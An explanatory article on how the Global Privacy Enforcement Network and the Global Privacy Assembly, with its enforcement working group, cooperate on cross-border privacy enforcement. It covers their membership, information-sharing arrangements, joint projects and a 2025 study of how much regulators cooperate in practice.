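# How the Global Privacy Enforcement Network and the Global Privacy Assembly Cooperate on Enforcement

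## What are the two bodies, and why are there two?

The Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) and the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) are two voluntary bodies through which the world's privacy regulators work together. GPEN is an informal network, begun in 2010, for practical cooperation on enforcement. The GPA is a worldwide assembly of privacy regulators that first met in 1979. Its scope is broader, and it meets yearly to adopt common positions. It also has a standing group on enforcement, the International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group (IEWG), whose work is similar to GPEN's. The two bodies are separate organisations, though many regulators belong to both, and neither can give orders to companies.

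### Privacy enforcement authorities and their borders

The members are privacy enforcement authorities, which many countries call data protection authorities. Examples include Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The usual definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum in which governments compare and coordinate policy. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Cross-border Co-operation in the Enforcement of Laws* (2007) defines an authority as a public body responsible for enforcing privacy law, with powers to investigate or bring enforcement proceedings. Under it, governments should make sure that the authority can deter and punish violations, obtain the information it needs, and make an offending organisation correct its practices.

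Those powers are much weaker abroad. If a company has its head office in one country, its servers in a second and its users in fifty more, an authority in any of the fifty may receive complaints. But the records that would settle them, and the staff who could explain those records, are in countries where the authority cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The OECD (2013) described authorities that cannot pursue complaints or investigate outside their borders. When they ask a foreign counterpart for help, they are hindered by weak powers, inconsistent laws and a shortage of resources. Several authorities may also pursue the same company at once and interfere with each other's work.

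Marie Shroff, then New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, said that more and more of the country's cases involved foreign companies. Until recently, she said, there had been "few available mechanisms" for working on them with other countries. Her comments appear in *Global Privacy Enforcement Network aims to facilitate cooperation* (2010), an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

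### GPEN

GPEN goes back to a Recommendation that the OECD Council adopted on 12 June 2007. OECD recommendations are political commitments and are not legally binding. Most of this one concerns how authorities should help each other. An authority that wants help should set out the facts and say what it will use any information for. The receiving authority may refuse, for example because helping would conflict with domestic law or its own priorities, but it should give its reasons. Both should keep non-public information confidential. The OECD intended this cooperation for the most serious violations, since cross-border work is complicated and resource-intensive.

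In paragraph 21, which led to GPEN, the OECD called on its member countries to foster an informal network of authorities "and other appropriate stakeholders". The network was to discuss the practical side of enforcement cooperation, share best practices, work towards shared enforcement priorities, and support joint enforcement initiatives and awareness campaigns.

The network took almost three years to form. The FTC invited its counterparts, and eleven authorities founded it on 10 March 2010, according to *Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN)* by UODO, Poland's regulator. The FTC announced that it had launched the network with authorities from eleven other countries, which makes twelve, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Privacy & Data Protection* (2010) put the number at thirteen that October. The founding group was small: the FTC and authorities from Australia, Canada, Israel, New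 Zealand and seven countries of western Europe.

The participants planned to hold periodic conference calls and meetings, compare enforcement trends, share investigative techniques and add material to a members-only website that the OECD would run. Another law firm's summary of the first action plan, Hunton's *Global Privacy Enforcement Authorities Launch Cooperative Network and Website*, also lists training and joint outreach. Jennifer Stoddart, then Canada's Privacy Commissioner, hoped for more and told the IAPP that authorities should end up taking "a more harmonized approach to issues".

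An authority joined by endorsing the action plan, which is still the closest thing GPEN has to a constitution. The current plan dates from 15 June 2012. GPEN amended one part of it in January 2013 and made further amendments in December 2022 and October 2023. GPEN's tasks remain close to those in paragraph 21. Members exchange information on enforcement issues and trends, build up each other's expertise, and keep a directory of contact points so that an investigator in one country knows whom to call in another. They also encourage the use of arrangements that let two or more authorities work on a case together.

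A small committee of member authorities runs the network. In 2010, applications went through the OECD's secretariat, but an authority that wants to take part now writes to the committee. Around the start of 2016, the committee had five members, according to *DPAs' Enforcement Network grows in numbers and reach*, from the trade publication Privacy Laws & Business: the FTC and the authorities of Canada, Israel, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. GPEN then had 59 member authorities in 43 jurisdictions. It now has more than 80, according to *2025 global privacy sweep examined websites and apps used by children*, a report from Guernsey's data protection authority, the ODPA.

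GPEN is open to any public authority that enforces laws with "the effect of protecting personal data", according to *FCC Joins Global Privacy Enforcement Network*, which the law firm Hunton published when the US telecommunications regulator became a member in 2014. A regulator can therefore join even if most of its work is unrelated to privacy. Companies and campaign groups cannot join, although the OECD's wording about other stakeholders had left room for a wider membership.

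GPEN has no legal powers, so it cannot demand documents, fine a company or make one member help another. In its yearly sweep, members check many websites or apps against the same questions. In this and other joint work, each member acts under its own national law. Much of the original problem therefore remains. About fifteen years after the Recommendation, the OECD reviewed it and judged its principles still solid, but found several gaps and challenges in cross-border enforcement. It suggested either more guidance or a revision of the text.

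### The Global Privacy Assembly

The GPA started as a conference in 1979, when Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) invited foreign counterparts to Bonn. The commissioners have met every year since, according to BfDI's *Global Privacy Assembly*. The event was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners for most of that time and became the GPA in 2019. It was largely European at first, with sixteen of the first twenty meetings held in Europe, according to the list of venues in the Global Privacy Assembly's *History of the Assembly*.

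For two decades the conference had few formal procedures. In 2000 the commissioners agreed on a procedure for adopting resolutions, and in 2001 on a process for accrediting members. They accredited the first 51 authorities in 2002 and passed their first five resolutions in 2003. The conference gained an executive committee in 2010. It did not pass its first resolution on coordinating enforcement until 2011, the year after GPEN's launch, and in 2014 it set up an arrangement for authorities to exchange case information. It has since grown to more than 130 member authorities.

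The GPA has no legal status either. Under the Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024), it consists of its accredited members acting collectively, and the members see no pressing need to incorporate it. One of its six purposes is cooperation among members, "in particular regarding enforcement actions". The others are promoting privacy rights, providing a forum for dialogue, adopting joint resolutions, meeting other international bodies and developing international standards.

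The Global Privacy Assembly has stricter admission rules than GPEN. An applicant must be a public entity with a proper legal basis, have the supervision of privacy law as one of its principal mandates, and work under legislation compatible with the main international instruments. It also needs adequate powers and "appropriate autonomy and independence". Members vote on new authorities, and in September 2025 they admitted the regulators of Singapore, Jamaica, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia. The Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) attaches a footnote on governance-related issues to the Saudi entry.

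Members make decisions at the yearly closed session, which only they and observers may attend. (The IEWG's "closed enforcement sessions" are separate and are explained below.) They try for consensus and otherwise decide by a majority of votes cast, with one vote per country however many authorities it has. A proposed resolution needs a sponsor and at least four co-sponsors, normally eight weeks before the meeting. After it is adopted, the sponsor provides a contact point for a year to answer questions about implementing it, and the Global Privacy Assembly encourages members to report what they have done in their own countries as a result. Members don't have to do anything, and resolutions are worded accordingly. *AI and Education*, from France's authority, CNIL, describes a resolution on AI in education in which the members encourage the education sector to deal with the risks to pupils'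 data.

Between annual meetings, the executive committee can propose a statement in the GPA's name, and members then have 14 days to opt out or abstain. If more than 10% do so, the GPA cannot issue the statement, but members who still want it may publish it as a joint statement without GPA branding. A joint statement signed by a dozen or so members is therefore not a position of the whole assembly, even if the signatories met through the GPA.

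A seven-seat executive committee manages the assembly between annual meetings. Members elect five of the seats for two-year terms, under rules that spread them across regions, and the other two go to the hosts of the last and next annual meetings. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, is the chair, and the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines provides the secretariat, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). At the most recent annual meeting, held in Brussels in the week of 16 November 2026, regulators discussed AI, children's online safety, deepfakes and smart glasses, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

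### The IEWG

Much of the GPA's work between conferences happens in working groups, which typically last one year. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group Reports* lists reports from enforcement groups in 2013, 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2019. The call for members of the group that reported in 2017 went out only at the end of November 2016, and the group held its first conference call on 21 December. Its instructions, reproduced in Global Privacy Assembly (2018), encouraged it to work with other networks of privacy enforcement authorities, so the conference already knew that such networks existed.

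A group that has to report back within a year and may then dissolve will struggle to follow an investigation, which can easily take longer. After the 2019 conference in Tirana, Albania, the GPA made the IEWG permanent. Its mandate comes from the strategic plan for 2019 to 2021, in which the members asked for "an active group considering live issues and concerns related to enforcement". The group was meant to focus on sharing experience and tactics, including experience of investigating multinational companies.

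The group has organised its work under three priorities ever since, set out most recently in the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025):

- **Foundations.** The IEWG prepares the ground for practical cooperation on companies and issues with global impact. This is the home of the closed enforcement sessions, confidential meetings at which members discuss live cross-border concerns.
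- **Tools.** It maintains and promotes a handbook on enforcement cooperation and an online library of public documents such as guidelines and investigation reports.
- **Awareness and communication.** It keeps track of the other networks of privacy authorities and stays in touch with them.

The closed enforcement sessions, at first called "safe space" sessions, were the main new feature of the permanent group's first year. By July 2021 the group had grown by more than 80% in under a year, to 29 member authorities from six continents, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2021). Canada, the United Kingdom and the FTC led it then. The co-chairs are now the authorities of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway, whose terms run until December 2026.

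### The three compared

| | GPEN | GPA | IEWG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | OECD Recommendation of 2007; launch in 2010 | Commissioners' conference, first held in 1979 | Temporary GPA groups; permanent since 2019 |
| Purpose | Practical cooperation on enforcement | Common positions, standards and dialogue, with enforcement as one purpose of six | Live enforcement issues, above all those involving multinationals |
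| Who may join | Any public authority that enforces a law with the effect of protecting personal data | Independent authorities with privacy as a principal mandate, by accreditation | GPA members that volunteer; observers by invitation |
| Main outputs | Sweeps, calls and meetings, contact directory | Resolutions and declarations | Closed enforcement sessions, handbook, joint statements by some members |
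| Legal force | None | None | None |

There are two bodies largely because of timing. In 2007, when the OECD wanted a network for enforcement staff, the commissioners' conference was a yearly meeting with no executive committee and no resolution on enforcement, so it was not an obvious place for the network. By the time the conference had a permanent enforcement group, GPEN had been running for nine years. The different entry rules also make a merger awkward, because a telecommunications regulator that easily qualifies for GPEN would find it harder to show that privacy is one of its principal mandates, as the Assembly requires.

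GPEN and the IEWG have heavily overlapping purposes, since both exist to let authorities share experience of investigations, talk in confidence and find partners for joint action. In a survey that graded regulators' networks by how far their work overlapped with the IEWG's, the Global Privacy Assembly (2021) described GPEN as an inclusive forum for dialogue, for exchanging information "(including on confidential matters)" and for joint actions. That description fits the IEWG almost as well. They differ most clearly in accountability, as the IEWG takes its mandate from the GPA's closed session and must report back to it, while GPEN's members set their own programme.

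## What links the two, and who belongs to both?

GPEN and the GPA share a handful of projects and many members, a few of which hold senior roles in both. The two appear to have no formal agreement, and GPEN is not a GPA observer.

### Formal status

In 2014 some regulators wanted a much closer tie between the two bodies. The GPA, then called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, had a temporary enforcement group led by the British and Canadian authorities. In its *Report of the International Enforcement Co-ordination Working Group* (2014), the group wrote that its work clearly overlapped with GPEN's and that this needed "pressing attention". It proposed that the two committees discuss options for "bringing GPEN within the governance arrangements of the International Conference". It added that any solution should preserve what GPEN did well, including its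 sweeps, and that the two bodies should coordinate better even if they stayed separate.

They did stay separate. GPEN kept its own committee and action plan, and the overlap grew once the IEWG became permanent.

The GPA has a "reciprocal recognition" category of observer that might suit GPEN. As of June 2026, the GPA's list of observers had two networks in that category: Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities (APPA), a regional forum, and the Common Thread Network of Commonwealth authorities. GPEN is not on the list under any heading, nor is it among the former observers, though the records from before 2015 are incomplete. The GPA's *Representation at Meetings of International Organisations* lists five bodies at which the GPA is itself an observer, including the OECD and the Council of Europe. GPEN is not one of them, but the list covers international organisations, and an informal network may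 not count as one.

The IEWG's work plan has for years included developing "existing and new mutual observation agreements". The wording implies that some already exist, probably including the GPA's arrangements with APPA and the Common Thread Network. But neither the Global Privacy Assembly's *IEWG Workplan* for 2024 nor the group's 2025 report names GPEN as a partner in such an agreement, and there is no sign that GPEN and the GPA ever concluded one.

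GPEN itself may have a looser tie to the GPA. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *International privacy networks*, GPEN includes "six different partner networks" as well as its member authorities. The office does not name the networks, so the GPA could be one of them. Observer status at the GPA would probably add little for GPEN, since nearly all of its members can attend the GPA's closed session in their own right.

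### The 2021 survey of networks

In February 2021 the IEWG wrote to 17 networks of privacy authorities, including GPEN, to ask about their purposes and current work. In July the Global Privacy Assembly reported that all 17 had replied. The IEWG published the answers as a chart, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Privacy and data protection networks* (2021), which grades each network's "intersection with IEWG focus" as some, much or significant. The scale is coarse and has no grade for a network that does not overlap at all.

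According to GPEN's entry, it was running a sweep on privacy and Covid-19 at the time and holding teleconferences on facial recognition. The IEWG also had a sub-group on facial recognition, and another that was questioning Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Zoom about video calling, which had grown suddenly during the pandemic. The two bodies were therefore working on many of the same issues in the same months.

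Based on the survey, the IEWG recommended permanent channels of communication with other networks, joint training and back-to-back events. It also planned to choose a lead member to deal with each network. Progress seems to have been slow. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group* (2022) lists "exploring collaboration and coordination opportunities" with GPEN and others as an aim for the coming year, and the group's next three annual reports contain similar aims.

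### The repository

The IEWG's online library also directs users to GPEN's material. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement cooperation repository* lists eleven GPEN resources, including a contact list, sweep materials and a discussion forum. That is more than it lists for any other outside network. It marks nine of them as in a "secure space", so a GPA member that has not joined GPEN can learn that these nine exist but presumably cannot open them.

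The library has been hard to keep up to date. Most of its content dated from its creation in 2019, and by 2021 some links no longer worked. Turkey's authority led a refresh that added more than 70 items from 14 authorities and networks. The IEWG also planned a three-member steering committee and, in the longer term, a better search function.

By July 2025 the group was considering using GPEN's website for the repository instead. Its work plan, which the Global Privacy Assembly published with that year's report, assigns Canada and Guernsey to discuss the idea with GPEN's committee. Canada's office already hosts and maintains GPEN's website and has sat on the committee since 2013, so it would be on both sides of the discussion.

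The plan is only to explore the idea, and the case for a move may have weakened since. In June 2026 the Global Privacy Assembly announced a new members-only area on its own website, which it hopes working groups will use.

### The Cybersecurity Community of Practice

The clearest joint project is the Cybersecurity Community of Practice, where cybersecurity staff from different authorities can compare experience. It grew out of a resolution the GPA adopted at its October 2022 conference in Istanbul, asking the IEWG to find out what cybersecurity responsibilities members had and how they might cooperate across borders.

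The IEWG set up a 16-member sub-group that December, coordinated by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. Forty-six GPA members answered its survey, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2023). Just under a third had duties under their country's cybersecurity laws as well as its privacy laws. Far fewer worked on cybersecurity with foreign counterparts than with agencies at home, and the obstacles they cited most often were limited resources and a lack of legal powers. At a closed enforcement session in June 2023, authorities generally preferred to keep using informal mechanisms in the short term.

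A community of practice suits that preference, because members need no new powers to join one. The GPA adopted the idea at its 2023 conference, along with the IEWG's other recommendations on cybersecurity. The plan from the start was for a group "across the GPA and Global Privacy Enforcement Network", according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2024). Under British leadership, the IEWG then drafted terms of reference and developed proposals to host the group on GPEN's website, which required approval from GPEN and the website's host. It also planned a webinar for members of both bodies in September 2024. The IEWG and GPEN published the terms of reference in October.

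By July 2025, almost three years after the resolution, the community had held only three online meetings, most recently to hear about the Dutch authority's research into cyberattacks and malware. The IEWG's 2025 plan includes raising the community's profile among the IEWG's own members, which suggests that interest could be higher. Still, the two bodies set up a standing group together without any general agreement between them. The GPA provided the mandate, and a British office did most of the organising.

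### How far the memberships overlap

GPEN grew from 59 member authorities in early 2016 to 64 about a year later. Guernsey's authority puts the current membership at more than 80, while a page from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada puts it at about 75, from 54 countries. The higher figure is probably more recent. The same page gives the GPA more than 110 members, but the Office's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on election as Chair* (2025) gives it more than 130.

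The IEWG is much smaller. It had 35 members in mid-2023, with three more authorities awaiting approval. Two years later it still had "over 35", according to Kastlová's (2025) *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation*, written for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

"Most GPEN members are also GPA members", according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Specialised networks*, and a comparison of the two membership lists bears this out. UODO, the Polish regulator, has published an undated list of GPEN members with 69 names on it. All but five also appear on the Global Privacy Assembly's list of accredited members, if one counts offices that have changed their name or replaced an older one. The five are:

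- the US Federal Communications Commission
- California's attorney general
- a South Korean ministry
- the Dutch consumer and markets regulator
- Macau's privacy office, which is a GPA observer

Four of these work mostly outside privacy, so their absence from the GPA is to be expected given its stricter entry rules.

The overlap is much smaller as a share of the GPA's membership. Only about half of GPA members are on the Polish list, though the share may be somewhat higher now that GPEN has grown. In 2025, according to Kastlová's list, GPEN had members in 17 of the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), while the GPA has members in all 30. The countries without a GPEN member include Austria, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Portugal and Sweden. Their authorities already work together daily under EU law and may feel less need for another network,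 although authorities in the 17 countries that joined also work together this way.

### The signatories of the 2024 scraping statement

The two bodies share so many members that people can easily credit one with the other's work. In October 2024, sixteen authorities adopted a concluding joint statement on data scraping, the automated extraction of data from websites. They came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Israel, Jersey, Mexico, Monaco, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

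All sixteen are on UODO's list of GPEN members. Argentina and Mexico appear there under the names of earlier offices, and the Mexican institute that signed the statement closed in March 2025. Kastlová's list is more recent and confirms ten of the sixteen, but it covers only the European Economic Area and countries whose privacy protection the EU has recognised as adequate.

The statement nevertheless came out of the IEWG's work and is not a GPEN act. Australia's authority led a confidential IEWG session in June 2021, an IEWG sub-group continued the work, and twelve members signed a first statement in August 2023. Canada's office then led the group's discussions with social media companies, which produced the concluding statement. GPEN has no role in the IEWG's account of these events, and more than fifty of the authorities on the Polish list did not sign. The statement is not a GPA resolution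 either, although all sixteen signatories are also GPA members.

The same caution applies to GPEN's work. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and 26 other authorities took part in GPEN's 2025 sweep, according to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Joins Global Privacy Enforcement Network in Examining Websites* (2026). Most of the participants named there are GPA members, but Macau's office also took part and is not a member.

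### Authorities with roles in both

Membership lists probably overstate how many authorities take an active part. The European Data Protection Board sent authorities a questionnaire in April 2025, and Kastlová analysed the replies of 18. She names Canada, Guernsey, Italy and the United Kingdom as authorities that mentioned taking part in GPEN's sweeps, and gives Canada and Norway as examples of cooperation through the IEWG. Several of these authorities are also among those that run the networks.

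| Authority | Role in GPEN | Role in the IEWG | Role in the GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Founding member; on the committee since 2013; hosts the website; joint coordinator of the 2025 sweep | Co-chair since 2019 | Chair since September 2025 |
| Guernsey | Joint coordinator of the 2025 sweep | Co-chair since January 2024; secretariat since January 2025 | On the executive committee since May 2026 |
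| United Kingdom | On the committee around 2016; joint coordinator of the 2025 sweep | Co-chair and secretariat until October 2021; coordinates the Cybersecurity Community of Practice | Member |
| Hong Kong | On the committee around 2016; took part in the 2025 sweep | Co-chair since October 2021 | Member |

An office that belongs to both bodies can carry work from one to the other, as Guernsey's has recently done. With the Canadian and British offices, it coordinated the 2025 sweep on children's privacy and wrote the report, which the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (2026) published in March. In May, GPA members elected it to fill a vacant seat on the executive committee until 2027. In November, it shared the sweep's findings at the GPA's conference in Brussels, according to Guernsey Press. GPEN did not need observer status to have its findings presented there, because Guernsey attended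 as a GPA member.

Individuals, as well as offices, link the two bodies. Guernsey's commissioner, Brent Homan, previously worked for the Canadian authority, where he created the GPEN sweep and co-chaired the GPA's IEWG.

Links like these can weaken when new office-holders take over. The terms of Guernsey, as IEWG secretariat, and the five co-chairs all end in December 2026, and the GPA does not appear to have named their successors yet. The group elected its current leaders in January 2024, after the previous terms had ended, so it may not choose new ones until early 2027.

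## What can authorities share and do together through them?

Authorities can use GPEN and the GPA to find out whom to contact, compare experience and, with some of the tools, exchange confidential information about investigations. None of the tools gives an authority a power it lacks under its national law. When authorities work on a case together, they mostly rely on national law and memoranda between two authorities.

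| Tool | Run by | Who may use it | Meant for confidential case information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact directory | GPEN | GPEN members | No |
| Restricted website | GPEN | GPEN members | Generally not |
| GPEN Alert | GPEN | Members that signed its memorandum | Yes |
| Cross Border Arrangement | GPA | Authorities that have joined it, including GPEN members outside the GPA | Yes |
| Closed enforcement sessions | IEWG | IEWG members; observers only if nothing confidential will come up | Yes |
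| Enforcement Cooperation Handbook | IEWG | Anyone | No |
| Transnational case map | IEWG | Anyone | No |

### GPEN's directory, website and alerts

The contact directory is the simplest tool. An investigator can use it to find a foreign counterpart, and the two of them decide what to do next.

GPEN's restricted website has a document library and a discussion forum, both for non-confidential material such as published findings. Members can also advertise training, secondments and jobs there, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement cooperation resources*. Kastlová notes that GPEN generally does not intend the site for non-public documents or files from particular cross-border investigations. An authority could ask on the forum whether anyone has looked into a certain kind of app, but it would have to send evidence about a company some other way. Members can talk on roughly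 monthly teleconferences and at a yearly workshop for investigators.

GPEN Alert was an attempt to fill the gap. On 25 October 2015, during the commissioners' conference in Amsterdam, the FTC and the authorities of Australia, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on using it. Participants could tell each other in confidence about their privacy investigations. The FTC's *Network News* (2015) described this as a starting point for sharing information and coordinating. An authority that learned a counterpart was interested in the same company could contact that counterpart directly. The technology came from Consumer Sentinel, the FTC system that gives US law enforcement agencies access to consumer complaints.

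Only eight authorities took part in Alert at its launch, when GPEN had about 59 members. It is unclear whether Alert still operates. The GPA's online library still listed it in July 2026, but much of that library dates from 2019, and Kastlová's account of GPEN's activities leaves Alert out. Several of the authorities she studied wanted a secure platform for exchanging information, so even if Alert is still running, it doesn't seem to meet that need.

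### The Cross Border Arrangement

The Cross Border Arrangement sets terms for exchanging information about cases. The GPA's members adopted it in 2014, opened it to participants in 2015 and amended it in 2017. According to the Council of Europe, some delegations had reservations during the negotiations, so the members did not intend it for sending personal data abroad. The amended version has minimum safeguards for authorities that do want to exchange personal data and lets others opt out.

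Any GPA member may apply to join, and so may any GPEN member without GPA accreditation. The form should take less than ten minutes to complete, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement FAQs*. The secretariat then checks that the applicant is eligible.

An authority can use the Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement* (2017) to refer a case, transfer a complaint or ask for help with an investigation. The authority should first check that its request is within scope and would not overburden the recipient. The recipient should acknowledge the request, preferably within two weeks. It may refuse or limit its help "at its sole discretion", for example because it lacks staff or has other priorities. It should then explain why in writing, within four weeks if feasible. Each side pays its own costs unless they agree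 otherwise.

The confidentiality terms are more demanding. They cover everything a participant receives, including the fact that another authority is investigating. The recipient may use the information only for the purpose the sender shared it for. It needs the sender's written consent to pass the information on, even to another authority in its own country. If a court or a member of the public asks for the information, the recipient should resist as far as it can and tell the sender immediately. An authority whose national law might force it to break these terms should say so before the exchange. The terms still apply after an authority leaves the Arrangement.

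Since the Arrangement is not legally binding, the main sanction is exclusion. The executive committee can recommend that the GPA suspend a participant or, in the most serious cases, expel it. In 2019 a GPA working group looked at what a binding version for transfers of personal data might contain. But the GPA's *Become a participant in Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement* notes that not all authorities can enter into binding arrangements.

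Few authorities have joined. In June 2026 the Global Privacy Assembly listed 19 participants, although the GPA has more than 130 members. Eleven of them joined in the first two months, and none has joined since August 2023. One of the 19, Mexico's institute, no longer exists. The FTC and the French, Japanese and South Korean authorities are not on the list, nor are Colombia and Guernsey, which co-chair the IEWG. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on exploring future options for international enforcement cooperation* (2017) already described raising participation as valuable, when the list had 12 names. It also noted that much cooperation takes place without any sharing of personal data. Authorities can cooperate without joining, which may be one reason why so few have joined.

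The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum's *Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement* (Global CAPE) is a similar arrangement outside both bodies. The Forum is a group of jurisdictions behind a privacy certification scheme for companies, but authorities from elsewhere may also take part in Global CAPE. Participants make requests on a standard form, and the authority receiving a request may decline it at its discretion. An authority legally required to disclose confidential information it has received should try to give the sender ten days' notice.

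The two arrangements differ more in who takes part. Among the countries Kastlová studied, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States participate in Global CAPE. Three of those five have no national authority in the GPA's Arrangement, while Ireland and others have joined the GPA's but are not on her list for Global CAPE. Australia has also joined the GPA's, but Kastlová did not study Australia, so her list does not show whether it participates in Global CAPE. An authority that wants standing terms with all its main partners may therefore need to join both.

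### Closed enforcement sessions

The IEWG's closed enforcement sessions are for discussion rather than exchanging files. Under the Global Privacy Assembly's *Closed Enforcement Session Framework* (2021), a member volunteers to lead a session and chooses a topic, which the co-chairs review. If the topic involves sensitive information, only IEWG members accredited to the GPA may attend, which excludes observers such as the OECD. The leader should send invitations a month ahead and papers a week ahead.

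A session lasts about an hour, mostly for discussion. Participants consider what the privacy concerns are, whether regulators need to respond, and whether responding together would help. Within seven days, the leader circulates a private note, which should keep confidential points general or unattributed. If the leader thinks more work is needed, the note includes proposals such as a sub-group, a coordinated action or a joint investigation. Participants then have another seven days to reply.

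A session can lead to a joint case, but the authorities need some other arrangement for running it, because the framework is explicitly not a basis for cooperation. The published results have mostly been guidance and statements. After discussing credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on other websites, members formed a sub-group that published guidelines in June 2022. Sessions on data scraping led to joint statements. In another session, Canada's office presented a technical analysis of a new brand of smart glasses, and a month later members were still considering what to do, according to the Global Privacy Assembly.

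The IEWG's mandate stresses multinational companies, but in 2020 its members said they would rather discuss specific privacy issues, or how to build their skills, than individual organisations. The sessions have also been less frequent than the four a year that the framework aims for. Between July 2024 and July 2025 the IEWG held one, at which Britain's authority presented its work on age verification and on recommender systems, which select content for users. The 2025 work plan provided for two.

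### The handbook and the case map

The Enforcement Cooperation Handbook is for authorities that want to cooperate but have little experience of it. It dates from 2015 and was originally meant to help authorities start cooperating under the Cross Border Arrangement, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement Cooperation Handbook* (2021). It covers the problems an authority may run into, different models of cooperation and how to choose between them. The IEWG last updated it in 2021 and wants to add more case studies.

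The transnational case map, first published in 2022, is a public record of enforcement cases with effects in more than one country. Each entry describes the case and the measure the authority imposed, names any cooperation mechanism it used, and links to further information. An authority dealing with a similar company can see what others did and whom to ask. But a case can appear on the map even if one authority handled it alone, so the number of cases does not show how much authorities cooperate. In July 2025 the map covered cases only up to mid-2024, and the Global Privacy Assembly reported that Colombia's authority would republish it after solving some technical problems.

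### National powers and the 23andMe investigation

What an authority may actually share depends on its national law. Some of the authorities in Kastlová's study face strict conditions:

- **France** can share information or help with an investigation only if its foreign ministry has concluded a binding agreement.
- **Switzerland** can cooperate formally only if the other authority guarantees that it would do the same in return.
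- **Canada** needs a written arrangement, and the conduct must be substantially similar to something that Canadian privacy law prohibits.
- **South Korea** cannot give third parties any documents that it collected in an investigation.

Many authorities are cautious even when the law allows them to do more. Article 50 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, tells authorities to take appropriate steps to assist foreign counterparts, including with investigations. Kastlová thinks its wording requires no further authorisation under national law. Most of the authorities she studied seem to read it more narrowly and often want a supplementary arrangement first.

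That arrangement is often a bilateral memorandum, a non-binding document setting out how two authorities will cooperate. A memorandum cannot override national law, but it can satisfy a legal requirement for written terms. It can also address the two countries' particular laws, which is harder for a text that has to suit authorities worldwide.

For example, the British and Canadian authorities jointly investigated 23andMe, a US genetic-testing company, in 2024 and 2025, each under its own privacy law. They worked under their bilateral memorandum and wrote terms of reference for this one case. They gathered evidence together and produced a preliminary report. After 23andMe entered bankruptcy proceedings, they sent its trustees a joint letter. Both said that combining their resources and expertise had helped.

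The two offices conducted the investigation under their own memorandum, not under GPEN or the GPA. Both offices belong to the two networks, joined the Cross Border Arrangement in October 2015, and take part in Global CAPE. Years of meetings in the networks may have made it easier for them to work together.

### How much do authorities cooperate in practice?

Such investigations are rare, according to Kastlová's study. She submitted it to the European Data Protection Board in September 2025, and the Board published it in February 2026. She received 18 questionnaire replies from authorities in the European Economic Area and in countries whose privacy protection the EU recognises as adequate. She also did desk research and compared privacy regulators with consumer protection and competition regulators.

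The sample is small and leaves out much of the world, including Australia, Colombia, Hong Kong and all of Africa, so it misses some of the GPA's most active members. The study also excludes the daily cooperation between European authorities under the GDPR. The authorities that replied may be more interested in international work than those that did not, in which case the true level of cooperation could be even lower.

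Half of the respondents reported at most one formal case of cooperation with an authority in a third country in the previous five years. Most could in theory use their investigative powers on behalf of a foreign authority, usually with legal limits, but none had ever done so. Britain and Canada were the most active. Respondents most often cited the law as an obstacle, followed by a lack of resources. One authority had a single inspector and no international department.

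More than half of the respondents thought some kind of investigative assistance would be useful, and nearly half said they would benefit from joint investigations and enforcement. Respondents most often wanted information about ongoing investigations.

Kastlová also argues that cooperation between authorities suffers from fragmentation among several overlapping forums with different mandates, and that some initiatives seem to have "limited enforcement value". She does not single out GPEN or the GPA, but her criticism fits the tools described above, because an authority can now join two networks, sign up to two sets of terms for exchanging information, and still need a bilateral memorandum.

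Her main technical proposal is an encrypted platform where authorities could exchange case files, announce new investigations and invite others to join them. She suggests modelling it on econsumer.gov, through which consumer protection agencies share complaints. The FTC hosts econsumer.gov's secure site on Consumer Sentinel, the system it also used as the basis for GPEN Alert. Privacy authorities have therefore already tried something close to this proposal, and it would be worth finding out why so few signed up for GPEN Alert at the start before building another platform.

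Kastlová recommends that European authorities and their partners engage more with GPEN and the GPA and coordinate activities to reduce duplication. She suggests that the new platform could be part of an existing forum or come under the Board and its partner authorities. The second option might be easier to set up because the members' laws would be more alike, but it would add another venue to a field she already considers fragmented. Other proposals, such as treaties that would let an authority enforce its decisions abroad, need governments to act.

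In its July 2025 report, the IEWG argued that cooperation, if done strategically, "expands our collective capacity to take action" and amplifies the impact. It cited its own closed sessions, training workshops and work on data scraping.

Some evidence supports the claim about capacity. The 23andMe case shows that two offices can achieve more by sharing the work, and Britain's authority told the Board that cooperation had led to the withdrawal of privacy-invasive products from the market. But the first example took place outside the IEWG, and the second concerns international cooperation in general. The IEWG's sessions probably help small authorities most, because an hour's discussion can give them the benefit of research they lack the resources to do themselves. Kastlová's count of formal cases would not include this kind of help, so it does not refute the IEWG's claim.

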